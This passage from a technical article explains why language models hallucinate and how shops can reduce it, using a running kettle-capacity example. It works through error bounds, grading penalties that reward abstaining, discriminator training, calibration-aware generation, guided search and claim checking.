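error rate ≥ a + b − V/E − δ = 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where δ measures how far the model's total probability for accepted answers differs from the training text's.

For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.5%. If the rule rejects 30% of valid examples and accepts 10% of errors, it misclassifies 20% overall. The model's rate of wrong dates must then be at least 39.5% minus δ.

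Kalai and colleagues also derive an estimated error rate for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a well-matched model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will do better on facts that appear often, such as the capitals of countries.

This result concerns the generator used as its own judge, so it doesn't prove that training against a separate discriminator reduces errors. But it suggests that neither the generator nor the discriminator can learn to recognise the kettle's correct capacity if nothing in the prompt or the training data reveals it. When the listing is in the prompt, validity is easy to judge, so the bound no longer forces a high error rate. This form of the bound is uninformative for a plain yes-or-no question, because there is one valid answer and one error, which makes V/E equal to 1.

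The bound also doesn't make hallucinations inevitable, as OpenAI points out in *Why language models hallucinate*, its summary of the research. A model can abstain when it is uncertain, but it then no longer matches its training text.

### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so it should always guess. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit.

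Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, a guess is worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a mistake costs three points.

Suppose a customer asks whether a kettle holds two litres. The shop's listing omits the capacity, and 60% of kettles hold two litres. Under ordinary grading, "yes" earns 0.6 points on average. With a penalty of three points for a wrong answer, it earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should reply that the listing doesn't give the capacity.

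Binary RAR changes the incentive in a simpler way, by giving an abstention the same reward as a correct answer. Neither rule is quite right for a shop, where the best reply depends on the listing. A stricter reward could give these scores:

| Answer | Listing gives 1.7 litres | Listing omits the capacity |
|---|---|---|
| "No, it holds 1.7 litres." | 1 | 0 |
| "Yes, two litres is fine." | 0 | 0 |
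| "The listing doesn't say." | 0 | 1 |

Binary RAR penalises only contradictions, so it would give all three answers a reward of 1 when the listing omits the capacity. The generator could then invent any capacity without lowering its reward.

### How a discriminator can punish "I don't know"

A discriminator can discourage honest abstentions even more strongly than an ordinary test does. Suppose 200 of the thousand listings omit the capacity. Customers who own the kettles gave the reference answers, so 120 of the answers are "yes", 80 are "no", and none are "the listing doesn't give the capacity".

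If "The listing doesn't say" never appears among the references, p is zero in the formula p/(p + q), so the best discriminator gives that reply a score of zero, however rarely the generator uses it. A generator that answers yes at random to 60% of these customers matches the share of yes answers in the references, so its answers score 0.5, although 48% of them are wrong. An ordinary test scores a wrong guess and an abstention both zero, but this discriminator scores the wrong guess higher.

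Including a few abstentions among the references doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 3.6% of the references are abstentions, as in Roy and colleagues' data on home products. If the generator abstains in 20% of cases, a discriminator that uses only this feature scores its abstentions at 0.036/(0.036 + 0.20), or about 0.15. If the generator abstains in 1% of cases, the score is about 0.78. Training therefore pushes the generator towards abstaining as often as the references do, whether or not the shop's listings contain the facts.

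The remedy is the one in the checklist for building the training set: reference answers that abstain exactly when the listing omits the fact.

### Leaving out only the doubtful parts

Refusing to give a long answer is wasteful, because most of its claims may be sound. When Luo and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to abstain whenever it was likely to be wrong, its average VeriScore on five tests of long answers fell from 65.6 to 30.2.

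Their alternative, Calibration-Aware Generation, is for models that write out their reasoning before the final answer. The model labels each step as reliable or unreliable, and the final answer uses mainly the reliable steps. For the kettle, the model might label "The listing gives 1.7 litres" as reliable and "It probably switches itself off" as unreliable. The customer would receive only "No, it holds 1.7 litres."

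To create training examples, Luo and colleagues let the original model reason and answer as usual. They checked the claims in each step against search results and labelled the step reliable if the share of supported claims reached a threshold. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to draw on the reliable steps and add nothing new. They trained the model on the labelled reasoning and rewritten answers with the ordinary likelihood loss. In a second round of training, smaller models learned from a larger model's word probabilities on the smaller models' outputs.

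| Model | Original | Labels and rewritten answers | After the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 65.6 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 67.5 | 73.1 | Not used |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 61.5 | 71.8 | Not used |

The labels helped the 14-billion-parameter model mainly when it also learned to act on them. Training with the labels but the original final answers gave an average of 68.0, almost no improvement. Training on the rewritten answers without the labels gave 69.7.

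The method also cut the 8-billion-parameter model's average time to produce an answer from 58 seconds to 37, because the final answers were 63% shorter. It still improved scores when the model received retrieved documents, the setting closest to a shop's, raising the average over two tests from 78.8 to 84.8.

VeriScore both labelled the training examples and graded the results, which is a reason for some caution. GPT-5 also wrote the target answers and was the model used for grading. A test with an unrelated checker would be more convincing.

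### A discriminator that guides the search for words

A developer can also use a discriminator without training the generator against it. In *Discriminative Adversarial Search for Abstractive Summarization*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) left the generator unchanged and used a discriminator to help choose its words.

They started from beam search, which builds several partial answers at once. At each step it tries possible next words for each partial answer and keeps the few results with the highest total log-probability. Scialom and colleagues added the discriminator's view of each partial answer:

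score = log(generator's probability) + α × log(discriminator's probability)

Suppose the generator has written "No, it holds" and gives "2" a probability of 0.6 and "1.7" a probability of 0.4. The discriminator, which is given the listing, assigns "2" a probability of 0.2 of being human-written and "1.7" a probability of 0.8. With α at 0, the search picks "2". With α at 1, the scores are about −2.12 for "2" and −1.14 for "1.7", so it picks "1.7". The search switches from "2" to "1.7" when α passes about 0.29.

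Scoring every possible word with the discriminator would take too long. With five partial answers and a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there would be 150,000 candidates at each step. The program scores only the candidates that the generator rates most likely. If it checks ten per step, a 20-word answer needs 200 scores. If the correct capacity isn't among those ten, the discriminator can't add it.

Scialom and colleagues then retrained the discriminator on the summaries it had helped to choose and repeated the process. They report that their summaries scored higher than those of the leading systems of the time on several automatic measures. But their discriminator learned to recognise human writing, so this search, like adversarial training, can improve style without checking facts.

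A simpler version today is to sample several complete answers and use the discriminator to choose one, as Cai and colleagues did with 16 answers to each mathematics problem. This avoids scoring every word, but the shop has to generate 16 answers to every customer question.

### Checking an answer before the customer reads it

A program can check and revise the finished answer much as FENCE does. It splits the answer into claims, compares each with the listing, and deletes or corrects the ones that fail. If the listing changes, the next check uses the new version, and neither model needs retraining.

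The time and computation needed depend on the number of claims. If a reply comparing three kettles makes 12 claims, the program needs one model call to split the reply, 12 to check the claims, and one to rewrite it if any fail. Checking the revised claims can take up to 12 more calls. A short reply such as "No, it holds 1.7 litres" needs only one check. Xie and colleagues consider such delays unacceptable in many products, so they use FENCE only to prepare training data. A small checker such as MiniCheck can reduce the computation, and the program can save time by checking the claims in parallel.

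A checker also raises false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 answers are faulty, a checker with the error rates assumed earlier flags about 46 faulty answers and 142 sound ones. If the program deletes everything the checker flags, about three customers lose a correct answer for every one who is spared a wrong answer. Having a stronger model review the flagged answers would help.

When there is no document to check against, a program can compare the model's answers with each other. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues had each of four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer 4,326 factual questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the program returned the first one, and otherwise it abstained. This reduced the number of wrong answers for every model, but also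 the number of correct ones.

Suppose, for example, that a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Two attempts are both right 49% of the time, both wrong 9% of the time, and different in the remaining 42%. Answering only when the two attempts agree reduces wrong answers from 30% to 9%, but it also reduces correct ones from 70% to 49%. On an ordinary test this looks like a failure, which is Kalai and colleagues' point about incentives. The check also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, such as always taking the capacity from the wrong line of the listing.

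The methods divide their costs differently between preparation and use:

| Method | Before release | For each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training against a discriminator | Reference answers, and training a second model | Nothing extra |
| Fact-checked reward | Evidence, and a check of every sampled answer | Nothing extra |
| Calibration-Aware Generation | Checked reasoning and rewritten answers | Less time in Luo and colleagues' tests |
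| Discriminator-guided search | Training a discriminator | Many discriminator scores |
| Checking and revising | Choosing or training a checker | A check for each claim, and sometimes a rewrite |

### Sorting 100 faulty answers

The best choice depends on why a shop's answers fail. Suppose staff collect 100 answers that customers or reviewers marked as faulty, along with their prompts, and sort the answers with a few simple tests. The counts are invented.

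| Cause | Test | Answers | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing source | The shop has the fact, but it was not in the prompt | 35 | Repair the search |
| Ignored source | The fact was in the prompt, but the answer stays the same when staff remove or change it | 20 | Fact-checked reward |
| Misread source | The answer uses the prompt but takes the wrong value from it | 15 | Claim-by-claim checking, then training on similar cases |
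| Guess | The shop's documents don't contain the fact | 20 | Abstention training |
| Unnatural style | The answer is correct but stiff, repetitive or too long | 10 | Discriminator |

The search comes first because it accounts for the largest group and no training method can supply a missing capacity. Suppose the repair fixes 28 of the 35 cases. In the other seven, the prompt still lacks the fact, and the generator should say so. Those seven join the 20 cases already left to abstention training, for a total of 27.

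A fact-checked reward suits the 20 cases where the generator ignored the source, because the checker can compare "Yes, most kettles can do that" with the listing. It can also help with the 15 cases where the generator misread the source, but only if the checker doesn't misread it too. Before using the checker, staff should test it on listings that mention two versions of a product, such as a 1.7-litre kettle and a 2.5-litre one. Until the generator improves, checking each claim before the customer reads the answer can catch some of these errors.

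To penalize the guesses, the reward has to count an unsupported claim as a failure. Binary RAR's rule would pass all 20 guesses if nothing in the documents contradicted them.

The discriminator is the first choice only for the ten answers with an unnatural style. If it also learns to compare answers with listings, it could help with the ignored and misread sources, for a total of 45 answers. But if its reference answers never admit that a fact is missing, it will push the generator to guess in the 27 cases where abstention training is meant to prevent guessing. The shop should therefore correct the reference answers before it adds a discriminator, then sort another 100 faulty answers to check whether guesses have increased.
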